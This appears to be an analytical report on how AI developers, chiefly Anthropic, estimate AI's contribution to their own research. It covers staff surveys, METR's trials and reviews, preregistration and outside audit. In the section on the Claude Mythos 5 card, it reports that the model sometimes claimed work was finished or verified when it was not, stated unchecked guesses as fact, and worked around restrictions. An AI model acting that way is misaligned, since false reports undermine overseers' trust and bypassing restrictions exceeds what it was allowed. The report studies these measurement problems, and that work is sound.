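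Before the trial, the programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. Economists and machine learning experts who had read a description of the trial were even further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

For a task that would have taken an hour without AI, programmers in METR's study thought they had taken 48 minutes with it, but they had taken about 71. METR paid them $150 an hour whether or not AI helped, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate its benefits and had simply misjudged how long their work took.

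The measured slowdown is now out of date. The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet through a code editor that fewer than half of them had tried before, and Becker and colleagues warned that later models might well speed up the same people. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that still citing the result three months later would be a mistake. The gap between believed and measured time savings may have lasted longer, because better tools do not necessarily make people better at judging how much time they save.

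METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The ten programmers who had taken part before now finished tasks in 18% less time when they could use AI, and the newcomers took 4% less. Both results are compatible with no effect, since the margins of error run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning group, and from 15% less to 9% more for the newcomers.

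METR believes the true gain was probably larger, because the trial lost many of the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some programmers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work by hand, and METR was now paying only $50 an hour. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done by hand.

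The participant who wrote about the first trial had also held back tasks that felt too important or daunting to do without AI. The 19% slowdown may therefore also be somewhat overstated, although Becker and colleagues still found a slowdown when they analysed the data in many other ways.

A company that wants to know how much its models help can therefore survey its staff, which probably overstates the gain, or run an experiment of this kind, which now probably understates it.

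The programmers in the first trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5, but there is no reason to think that the error is the same for different people, tools and years. Dividing Anthropic's fourfold gain by 1.5, which gives about 2.7, is therefore not a reliable correction. METR knows of only one study, the 2025 trial, that has compared a survey with an experiment on the same people using the same measure.

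### Faster work or more valuable work?

People may also answer a different question from the one that matters. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked separate questions about speed (how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI) and value (how much more they produced that they, their team or their managers would care about). The median answer was threefold for speed, but only 1.4-fold to twofold for value, depending on the question.

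METR gives an example of how staff can truthfully report a large speedup even if AI has added little value to their work. Suppose an academic spends four hours of a forty-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand, and does everything else at the usual pace. The week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI, so the academic can truthfully report working 3.9 times as fast. But the academic would never have built the website without AI, and it may be worth very little. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff have answered in this way, which would lead them to overestimate their gains.

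Wording affected the answers even among the questions about value. METR asked respondents how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI, and also what fraction of the value they would still have produced without it. It designed the two questions so that a consistent person would give roughly equivalent answers, but the results differed noticeably. A company that asked only one such question could not detect the discrepancy.

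METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR's tentative explanation is that they knew about the 2025 trial and discounted their own impressions because of it. But they may have discounted them too much, or AI may help less with their work. If METR's explanation is right, people's answers depend on what they have read about AI as well as on how much it helps them.

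Some high answers look like plain exaggeration. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It found public results of the work for two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. In another case, it thought that agents were doing an impressive amount of productive work, but that the person had described an increase in quantity rather than value.

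These seven were extreme cases, and METR still considers averages of around twofold plausible. The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep using AI for that month, which suggests they believed it was helping them. But METR treats this as weak evidence, partly because employers receive most of the benefit of faster work. Only about 2% of the people it contacted by email responded, so the sample may overrepresent those with strong views about AI.

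### Credit, job security and employers' expectations

When a company asks its staff whether AI could replace a researcher, they have to separate their own contribution from the model's. People do this poorly even with human partners. In *Egocentric Biases in Availability and Attribution* (1979), Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly asked married couples to estimate their own share of various household activities. The two shares usually added up to more than 100%. People also remembered more examples of their own contributions than of their spouse's. They overclaimed responsibility for causing arguments too, so vanity can't be the whole explanation.

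A researcher who works with agents might make the same mistake, because they remember choosing the problem and spotting the suspicious result but never saw most of the work the agents did overnight. This would lead staff to understate how much of the work is automated. But the finding about spouses may not apply to software, and people may give an impressive new tool too much credit, as some of Anthropic's staff did when they first used Mythos Preview.

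Self-interest could also bias the answers in either direction. An employee who fears losing their job has a reason to say that no model could do it. The same employee has a reason to exaggerate how much AI helps them, since a company deciding whom to keep will presumably favour people who get a lot out of its tools. Employers' expectations strengthen this second motive. Some engineers elsewhere have described pressure to appear to use AI, and that pressure could be greater at a company that sells the tool.

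When a survey is for a safety framework, staff may also know that a "yes" on whether AI could replace researchers would be inconvenient for their employer. So one person could have reasons to report a very large gain in productivity and still say a firm "no" to replacement. This is speculation about motives, and it would be unfair to assume that Anthropic's researchers answered dishonestly. But Anthropic contacted some participants about their answers, so it could identify who took part, and anonymity did not protect them from these pressures.

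### How Anthropic got from five to none

Anthropic has published the results of staff surveys for three successive models. The table converts its percentage gains into multiples.

| Model | Who took part | Could it replace an entry-level researcher? | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 18 people, mostly heavy users of Claude Code | None said it had reached the threshold; 2 called it a near-complete replacement | Median 2 times, mean 3.2 |
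| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 people, including lighter users | First answers: 2 said it already could, 3 said it was likely within three months, 11 said it was unlikely | Median 2 times, mean 2.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 18 people for the replacement question, 130 for productivity | 1 said it already could, 4 gave it a 50% chance within three months | About 4 times |

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic had the participants spend more than two hours testing the model on their own work. It also set two conditions for using the survey to help rule out AI R&D-4, the old threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. Fewer than half of the participants had to think the model could fully automate such a job, and their median estimate of the productivity gain had to be below threefold. The results easily met both conditions.

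The survey mattered more for Opus 4.6 because that model had passed most of the automated tests Anthropic had relied on until then. The company deliberately recruited a broader group this time because it thought the heaviest users might have work that was unusually easy to automate, though it acknowledged that light users might not know the model well enough to judge it. The change was sensible but makes the two surveys hard to compare. The median gain stayed at twofold, which could mean either that the new model was no more helpful or that less enthusiastic people were answering.

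Anthropic said it would expect many positive answers in the second survey, across most kinds of work, about a model that had reached the threshold. It did not set a rule for interpreting the result.

The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better software around it. Five of the 16 respondents said this was likely or already possible. Several of the five gave other answers that seemed inconsistent. For example, some doubted the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help, and others reported very little benefit from using it.

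Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. The summary in the Anthropic system card then gave the result as 0 of 16. The original answers appeared on the next page, so the company did not hide them, but someone who read only the summary would not have known that nearly a third of the participants had first answered differently.

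Anthropic followed up only with the people who thought the model might be good enough. It was reasonable to ask about answers that didn't make sense, but some of the other eleven could have misunderstood the question too, perhaps by imagining a replacement for a much more senior researcher. The follow-up could therefore reduce the number of positive answers but not increase it.

Even a genuine result of 0 of 16 would be weak evidence that staff agreed. If the participants were a random sample, the result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 17% of all technical staff believing the model could do the job. Anthropic did not claim that the sample was random.

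### What METR found when it reviewed the survey

METR saw Anthropic's questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. Its most serious criticism of the questions, in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), concerns the available answers. The most sceptical was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 participants had seen a 40% chance of the model reaching the threshold, they would all have chosen this answer, and Anthropic could have reported that nobody expected the model to reach it. Yet a 40% chance would be alarming in a report meant to show that the risk was very low.

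METR also doubted that the staff could answer reliably, given the results of its 2025 trial. It was especially sceptical that they could predict how much improved software would help a model they had not used for long.

Other criticisms concerned the survey's framing. Its title named the safety level that Anthropic was deciding whether to apply, and its first line described the survey as one of the main inputs to that decision. The table containing the crucial question covered the abilities of an entry-level researcher "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this could lead staff to understate what the model could do. It classed these faults as minor issues, along with the small sample and the selective follow-up.

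The reported total was also wrong. One of the five people Anthropic contacted again never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may have been true, but it would be a reason to leave the person out rather than count the answer as a "no". According to METR, an accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one didn't directly answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this in its risk report.

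Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, had warned when the card came out that such a survey left room for groupthink and professional or social pressure. METR's findings partly allay that concern. METR had no reason to believe that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five to change their answers, though it saw only summaries of what they said.

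METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. But it relied on other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was automating any dangerous field of science. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's report. So the survey seems to have produced the right answer without giving outsiders enough reason to believe it.

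METR's broader objection, which would apply even to a perfect survey, is that a model can be dangerous without replacing a researcher. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction, progress could still accelerate enormously. Every participant could then correctly answer "no" to the replacement question even though the risk it was meant to detect was already present.

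Anthropic had less to gain from a "no" than the flaws in its survey might suggest. A "yes" would have been embarrassing or newsworthy, but it would have required little that the company wasn't already doing. Opus 4.6 already had the security required by the AI R&D-4 threshold, and Anthropic chose to publish the written safety case the threshold called for because it considered the answer too uncertain to rely on. It described its case for ruling out the threshold as "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected models would probably cross it in the near future.

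### Mythos Preview and the credit for faster progress

In the next survey, Anthropic published participants' first answers and did not contact anyone about them. One of 18 participants thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so with three more months of work on its software.

Staff gave almost the same first answers in February and April. In February, five of 16 said that Opus 4.6 could already do the job or was likely to within three months, and in April, five of 18 gave similar answers about Mythos Preview. The headline results rose from none of 16 to five of 18 because Anthropic followed up on the first answers in February but not in April. The similarity of the first answers is puzzling, because Mythos Preview was a much stronger model and staff reported twice the gain in productivity. The groups may have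 been too small or too different to show a real change, or staff may have raised their standard for a replacement as the models improved.

Anthropic wrote that it suspected the survey numbers would fall if it discussed the question with participants, as they had the last time. But that time, the company had spoken only to people who could lower the numbers. Publishing the unedited answers was still an improvement, because readers could decide how much to discount them.

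The fourfold gain would have exceeded the threefold limit that Anthropic had set for the Opus 4.5 survey, though it came from a different and much larger group, and Anthropic had by then dropped the threshold that the limit was part of. Exceeding the limit would have meant only that a survey could no longer help rule out that Mythos Preview could replace a researcher, not that the model could do so. But Anthropic did not mention the old limit when it reported the new figure, so a reader would have to compare the two cards to notice it.

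Staff testimony also mattered to the more consequential question of why Anthropic's models had started to improve faster. The company combines the results of hundreds of tests into a single capability index. In the run-up to Mythos Preview, the index rose 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on which earlier model Anthropic took as the turning point. The estimate is imprecise because few tests are hard enough for the newest model. But if AI had caused most of the change, the company might have reached the doubling that its policy treats as dramatic acceleration.

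Anthropic concluded that people had caused it. The company interviewed the researchers behind the advances it could identify, and they confirmed that they had worked without significant help from the weaker models available at the time. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were commercially or scientifically sensitive. It gave some external reviewers more information.

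The explanation is plausible. Those models were less capable, and outsiders who had used similar ones could judge that the models were unlikely to have made a major discovery alone. But Anthropic asked the people who would receive the credit whether they deserved it, and Ross and Sicoly's finding suggests some exaggeration in their answers. The argument also covers only the gains that Anthropic could trace to particular advances, and many small improvements may have been harder to trace.

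The interviews are also somewhat hard to reconcile with the earlier surveys, in which staff said Opus 4.5 had doubled their productivity. The researchers may have made their advances before they had that model. Or AI may have doubled how much ordinary work they could do while contributing little to the ideas that mattered. If neither explanation is right, staff either overestimated AI's help when surveyed or underestimated it when interviewed.

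Anthropic also noted that the index shows only how quickly the company built Mythos Preview with help from earlier models, not how much Mythos Preview will speed up work on its successors. This is correct, but it leaves the company more dependent on its staff's impressions of the new model, which are hard to trust.

Anthropic did check some of those impressions, but only the early claims that the model had made a major research contribution. In some cases, it became less clear who deserved the credit once the company reconstructed the full sequence of events.

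Anthropic had twice scrutinised evidence that AI was doing more, but had not described an equally careful search for evidence that people were doing less than they thought. Each decision was understandable, because a claim that might require a change of policy deserves extra attention, but together they could correct only overestimates of AI's contribution. A fairer check would have taken a random sample of recent advances, including those that everyone credited to a person, and searched the records for what AI had contributed to each.

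### From surveys to recorded mistakes

The chapter on AI research in the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 has no section on a staff survey. Anthropic relied mainly on its researchers' day-to-day experience with the model to conclude that it could not replace them, and gave examples of mistakes from a sample of 886 uses. Its finding about the pace of progress was based partly on unpublished internal measures of acceleration.

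Claude itself searched the sample for clear problems and for mistakes that a competent employee would not make. Of the types that Anthropic illustrated, the most common was stating an unchecked guess as a fact, which occurred in 41 of the 886 uses. In 16, the model said it had finished or verified work when it hadn't, and in nine it worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

These records are better evidence than a survey in one respect, because they show what the model did rather than what somebody remembers, and readers can judge the published excerpts for themselves. But Anthropic did not say how often its human researchers make comparable mistakes, so a rate of less than 5% for unchecked guesses could be better or worse than a typical new employee's. A new employee would also presumably be less likely to leave a written record of every guess.

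The search was also one-sided, because it looked for cases where the model fell short, not ones where it did better than a person would have. Anthropic did include four examples of ordinary use, and in one, a single request led the model to strengthen a whole testing system. But Anthropic used the mistakes, not these examples, to support its finding that the model couldn't replace its staff.

In its July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic still referred to a threshold for dramatic acceleration attributable to AI. Staff are poorly placed to say whether a model has crossed that threshold. An engineer may have a fair idea of whether a junior colleague could have done what Claude did last week. But nobody at the company has seen how fast it would have progressed overall without AI, so surveying more people would not solve the problem.

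### How a company could ask better questions

Surveys remain useful for learning what tests and logs cannot show, such as which parts of the job people still do not trust AI with. A company can also easily survey its own staff, which outsiders could not do. METR recommends that developers ask about the value of work rather than its speed, and define value carefully. In its review of the Opus 4.6 survey, METR also recommends that they use neutral wording, question more people, and report how long participants had used the model. It suggests adding an answer option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

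METR would also prefer to hear from managers or productivity specialists than from the employees who use the tools. Managers and specialists can compare the output of many people, and someone who decides what to spend on AI already has to think about what it achieves. Asking them might well reduce honest misjudgement, but it could make the incentive problem worse, because a manager who has argued for a large AI budget may be reluctant to report that the money achieved little.

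METR has also suggested giving the answers consequences. It asked people how much salary they would give up to keep their AI tools, but everyone knew that they would not have to pay. In a future survey, it might take the tools away from some participants for a month. People who claimed a threefold gain would then have to decide whether they believed it enough to give up real money. Those who lost the tools could compare working with AI to a real month without it instead of an imagined one.

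METR also hopes to survey the same people repeatedly. Its respondents recalled a 1.3-fold gain in value from AI in March 2025, reported a twofold gain in March 2026, and predicted a 2.5-fold gain for March 2027. Asking them again in 2027 would show whether their predictions matched their later impressions, but not whether either was accurate. The gain they recalled from early 2025 is close to what the programmers in METR's first trial believed at the time, when AI was in fact slowing them down.

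## What would fixing the measurement in advance achieve?

Even a company that asks good questions can wait for the answers before deciding which to report and how to interpret them. Preregistration removes much of this freedom. Researchers record their question, measure and analysis, publicly or with a third party, before they see the data. Readers can then compare the plan with the published result.

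### Choices that a plan removes

*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) reviewed studies of AI coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity or something related to it. A typical study used five. A developer that tracks dozens of measures internally will probably find that some rose sharply and others barely moved. If it has registered one as its main measure in advance, readers will notice when it leads with another.

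A plan can also fix whom to ask, how to word the question, when to stop collecting answers and which answers to discard. These details can change the result. METR discarded 10 of the 359 responses to its 2026 survey for containing too many inconsistencies, and found that a stricter or looser filter could change the median answer about speed. METR disclosed this, but a company that wanted a particular number could try several filters and report only one.

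Ordinary preregistration still lets researchers leave a result they dislike unpublished. Registered reports, which more than 300 scientific journals have offered, also address this problem. According to the Center for Open Science's *Registered Reports*, a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect data and provisionally agrees to publish the study. The journal can later reject the paper for departing from the plan or for poor quality, but not for its results.

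### The record in other fields

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, funded by the same US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later. All of the later trials had been on a public register before publication, but none of the earlier ones had.

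Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other outcome related to heart disease. Without a declared main outcome, those 12 might have been reported as successes.

Kaplan and Irvin warn that they can't show registration caused the change. Ordinary medical care had improved, which makes a new treatment's benefit harder to detect, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. Registration before publication is also weaker than registration before the data come in. They list 18 of the 25 later trials as starting before 2000, so some may have registered well after they began.

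*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but in only 44% of the registered reports. In the preprint, the figure for registered reports rises only to 50% when replications are excluded. Some of the gap could arise because researchers choose registered reports for hypotheses they doubt, but it is hard to believe that psychologists are right 96% of the time.

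Registered reports combine a plan with outside review and a promise to publish. The evidence for a plan alone is mixed. *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) analysed nearly 16,000 test results from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. It found no evidence that registration by itself reduced p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. Many registrations were too vague to constrain the analysis. Trials that had also registered a detailed analysis plan showed signs of less p-hacking.

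Even a detailed plan achieves little if nobody compares it with the results. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. In 58 of them, the published outcomes did not properly match the registered ones. Researchers correctly reported only 76% of their main outcomes and added 365 new outcomes without saying so. The rules allowed them to change outcomes if they declared the changes, but they seldom declared them.

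Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23, and two of the five rejected every letter. So outsiders could easily prove the mismatches but had difficulty getting them corrected. Checking a trial took between one and seven hours. At that rate, checking the few system cards that the leading AI developers publish each year would be a small burden.

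### Preregistered studies of AI

Researchers have preregistered several experiments on how much AI helps people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks attempting a series of tasks, about half of them with AI and the rest with only the internet. The registered main outcome was finishing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI finished all three, as did five of the 76 without.

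The same experiment could have produced a different headline. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI successfully grew cells, compared with 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference. A company selling AI to laboratories might have led with that finding, while a company reassuring a regulator would have preferred the main result. Because Hong and colleagues had registered their main outcome in advance, they had to lead with it, but they could still publish the others, labelled as secondary or exploratory.

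In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) report a preregistered experiment with 151 participants, nearly all professional programmers. They found that code written with AI was no easier or harder for other people to extend than code written without it. They ran the experiment in late 2024, before coding agents were common, so it is weak evidence about the agents developers use now.

At least one preregistered study comes from inside an AI developer. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research in its fellowship programme. They preregistered the marking scheme for a quiz and the rules for disqualifying participants. People with AI scored about four points lower out of 27 and did not finish significantly faster. The result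 is awkward for Anthropic, which sells a coding assistant, although the assistant in the experiment ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

None of these experiments measured how much AI contributes to AI research. No developer appears to have publicly registered a study of that question, though proposed standards for reporting AI tests already encourage registration. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state what results would have changed their conclusion, and whether they registered this interpretation publicly or with a credible third party. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting template, asks whether a verifiable plan, including the criteria for choosing tasks, existed before anyone built the test.

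### A plan that a developer could register

The table sketches a plan for a staff survey like Anthropic's. The numbers are only examples.

| What to fix | Example of a registered commitment |
|---|---|
| Model | The first model that the company gives to most of its research staff after the registration date, with the exact version recorded |
| Respondents | 200 research staff chosen at random from those who have used the model for at least ten working days; the survey closes after two weeks |
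| Question about replacement | The chance, from 0% to 100%, that the model could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it |
| Notion of uplift | Value: how many months of work without AI it would have taken to deliver something as valuable as last month's work |
| Unclear answers | Interviewers put the same neutral questions to a random quarter of respondents, whatever they first answered; the company publishes both sets of answers |
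| Conversion to progress | Greenblatt's formula, with the median uplift as *L*, and *a* set at 0.3, 0.55 and 0.7 |
| Decision | The company treats its threshold as crossed if the progress multiplier reaches 2 for any of these values of *a*, or if more than 10% of respondents put the chance of replacement at 50% or higher |
| Publication | Full results within 60 days, whatever they are and whether or not the company releases the model, with every departure from the plan marked |

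The exact version matters because a company can update a model without changing its name. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), a preregistered test of three leading models, used a program that checked after every request whether the registered version had answered, and stopped if it had not.

The exact wording matters for a similar reason. Anthropic surveyed staff on what Claude Opus 4.6 could do after "modest" improvements to its software, but the company's risk report left out the word "modest". METR pointed out that this slightly overstated the result, because staff had not ruled out that larger improvements would be enough. METR expected Anthropic to restore the word.

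Fixing the conversion in advance would matter most when the result falls near a threshold. With a median uplift of four, for example, a company that picks *a* after the survey can choose a value that puts it above or below a threshold of 2. The rule in the table is strict because it counts the threshold as crossed if any of the three values of *a* gives that result. A developer might reasonably use only the middle value, as long as it says so before it knows the median.

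### The survey of 16 people under fixed rules

In the Opus 4.6 survey, five of 16 answers were positive before Anthropic followed up. Anthropic reported no positive answers afterwards, but both results are less precise than they look.

Suppose the 16 were a random sample, and that a share *p* of all research staff would answer "yes". The chance that none of the 16 does so is

(1 − *p*)^16

which falls to 5% when *p* is about 17%, and that gives the upper limit of 17% for a result of 0 of 16. This limit is one-sided. A standard two-sided interval, which allows for error in both directions, extends to 21%.

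The table uses two-sided intervals to compare four ways of counting the same survey.

| Rule for counting | "Yes" answers | 95% interval for all staff |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | 5 of 16 (31%) | 11% to 59% |
| Revised answers, with the person who never directly answered counted as "yes" | 1 of 16 (6%) | 0.2% to 30% |
| Revised answers, with that person left out | 0 of 15 | 0% to 22% |
| Revised answers, with that person counted as "no", as Anthropic did | 0 of 16 | 0% to 21% |

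The last three rows support almost the same conclusions about staff as a whole, so Anthropic's mistake about the missing answer had little effect on the statistics. The follow-up mattered much more, because it changed the result from nearly a third to zero. A plan would have specified in advance whether the first or the revised answers counted.

A rule to follow up on both "yes" and "no" answers might also have changed the revised answers. Suppose four of the 16 participants believed the model could do the job and twelve didn't, and a quarter of each group misread the question. One of the four would wrongly answer "no" and three of the twelve would wrongly answer "yes", giving six "yes" answers. If the company contacted only those six, it would correct the three mistaken answers and report three. If it contacted everyone, it would report the correct figure of four. At Anthropic, contacting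 everyone would have taken only eleven more conversations.

A larger sample would have made a negative result more convincing. If none of 59 randomly chosen people had said "yes", Anthropic could have ruled out, at 95% confidence, that more than 5% of staff held that view. To rule out more than 1%, it would have needed about 300 people. But a larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of what staff believe, and staff could be wrong about the model.

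A fixed rule for turning the answers into a decision might have made the follow-up unnecessary. If Anthropic had kept the two conditions it set for Opus 4.5, the first answers for Opus 4.6 would have easily met them, because five of 16 (31%) is fewer than half and the median gain was twofold, below the threefold limit. Anthropic could have published those answers and reached the same conclusion without asking anyone to reconsider.

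A more cautious rule would have required the whole interval to lie below 50%. The interval for 5 of 16 runs up to 59%, so the survey could not rule out that most staff thought the model was good enough or soon would be. Under that rule, Anthropic could not have used the first answers to rule out the threshold. Either rule is defensible, but registering one would have made Anthropic choose before it knew which gave the more convenient result.

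### Pilots, secrecy and bad measures

Preregistration works best when the data don't yet exist. But in research on AI, anyone with access to a model can test it repeatedly before registering a plan, and a newer model may have replaced it by the time the study is finished. To address both problems, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers register their whole procedure, along with a rule for which future models qualify, and then run it on the first qualifying model released.

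Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, AI models had to identify AI-written reviews of scientific papers among reviews from 2020, which people had presumably written. Some prompts and settings led a model to report AI-written reviews anyway. When the researchers applied the same prompts and settings to the next model, the false result disappeared in 73.9% of cases, and in 72.7% of cases in the other task. They then registered the experiment itself in March 2026. Of seven set-ups that had produced a false result on the previous model, six did not produce one on the first qualifying model released afterwards.

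A developer could use the same idea by registering a survey before it finishes training its next model. This would stop it from adjusting the questions to suit that model's results, but it would not fix flaws that affect every model equally, such as the coarse answer options in Anthropic's survey. Someone outside the company would have to read the plan and object to such flaws, as reviewers do for a registered report.

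A developer could also use pilot studies to find the question that gives the answer it wants, and then register only that question. A plan should therefore list the pilots that came before it. Shen and Tamkin described all four of theirs. In the last one, people with AI finished significantly faster, but the researchers noticed that people without AI were struggling with basic Python syntax, which had nothing to do with the library they were learning. They sensibly added hints for the main study, and the difference in speed was no longer significant.

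A developer may also have good reasons to keep its plan private, since the plan could reveal when a new model is due or what the developer expects it to do. The developer could instead lodge a sealed plan with a third party and publish it with the results. The third party would need to confirm how many plans the developer had lodged and when, because a developer that lodged ten could otherwise publish only the one that turned out best. The arrangement depends on finding a third party that both the developer and the public trust.

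More basically, a developer can register a poor measure and follow its plan perfectly. If Anthropic had registered Claude's share of merged code, it could have reported "more than 80%" as planned, and readers would still not know how much faster its research was going. Hong and colleagues' main outcome was so difficult that only nine of 153 people achieved it, which left little chance of detecting a moderate benefit from AI. If METR had registered only its programmers' own estimates in 2025, it would have followed its plan and reported a time saving that did not exist.

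METR suggests that developers also report how efficiently their algorithms use computing power over time, and how much they spend on different parts of their research. Registering such figures alongside a survey would make it harder to hide a weak measure. But the developer would need to say in advance how it would weigh them, or it could again emphasise whichever suited its audience.

OpenAI announced a date for its automated research intern but did not preregister a test, so no result would clearly have counted as failure. It could still preregister one for its 2028 goal of a "legitimate AI researcher" by publishing the kinds of task, the required success rate and the permitted amount of human help now, before it has a system to measure.

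## How much can outside reviewers verify?

A company that registers its plan in advance still collects the data and does the calculations itself. Outsiders who want more assurance need someone independent to examine the raw answers, logs and calculations. METR has carried out the best-documented reviews of this kind, under agreements that set out what it could see and publish.

### The terms of METR's reviews

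A small team at METR began reviewing Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on 6 March, when the company gave them an unpublished supplement. The supplement included the questions from the staff survey, summaries of the follow-up conversations, an internal review of the report and some results of Anthropic's monitoring for signs of faster research. The team could also discuss the material with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel.

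METR's nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic redact sensitive information or veto the whole review. METR could reveal that redactions had been made. Anthropic used neither power, but it had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would probably have attracted attention. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no veto.

METR showed Anthropic a list of disagreements in March and a draft in April, then published two versions of the review. The first assessed the report as written, and the second assessed it with the corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. Only the first version, which METR recommends to readers, lists the miscounted survey answer as a significant problem. Anthropic could therefore fix its mistakes without erasing the record of them. But METR did not judge whether the company was right to keep so much of the underlying evidence private.

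The companies had less control over METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could escape human control. METR tested the companies' internal models and could read the unedited reasoning the models write before they answer. The companies also shared unpublished information about how staff used AI and how the pace of progress was changing. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what unpublished information METR could disclose. No company could veto the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

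Until a company approved the release of its information, it could withdraw without public notice. The four named companies stayed, but readers would not know if a fifth had withdrawn. Companies could also redact or anonymise unpublished information, and METR disclosed these changes only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. It contested redactions only when it had a fairly strong reason to, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and its candour about these compromises is reassuring. But a reader commented under METR's summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company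 needs the evaluation".

Donors fund METR, so it does not depend on the companies for money. Its *Updates* page reports commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But METR needs the companies' models and records to do this work, and it also accepts free use of their models for its research.

METR conducted its most detailed study of research automation at Anthropic. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, it had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working there, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test results, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building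 AI*.

Anthropic could redact any unpublished information from the results of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR could disclose whether its findings depended on what was missing. METR reported that they did, and that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. They still have to trust METR's interpretation, and METR thought that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings.

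### What a reviewer can settle

The table lists some claims that developers have made or might make and shows how far a reviewer with good access could check each one.

| Claim | What the reviewer could examine | What would stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrote over 80% of merged code | The rules for tracing authorship, and a sample of the code | How much the code was worth |
| No respondent thought a model could replace a junior researcher | The questions, the raw answers and notes of any follow-up | Whether the respondents were right |
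| Models are improving twice as fast as before | Results for released and unreleased models, and records of computing power | Whether the tests represent real research |
| People made the advances behind the faster progress | Messages, drafts, agents' logs and experiment records | Who deserves the credit for an idea |
| The company would make much less progress without its researchers | Projects on which people had little involvement | What would happen to the whole company without them |

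A patient reviewer can settle questions of wording and counting. METR found the miscounted survey answer, which nobody could have done from the published report alone. Internal data could also help reviewers interpret the eightfold rise in code per engineer. Kwa thinks it could at least partly settle whether the new code is equivalent to the old. For example, a reviewer could compare samples from before and after engineers had AI to see how many lines similar jobs took.

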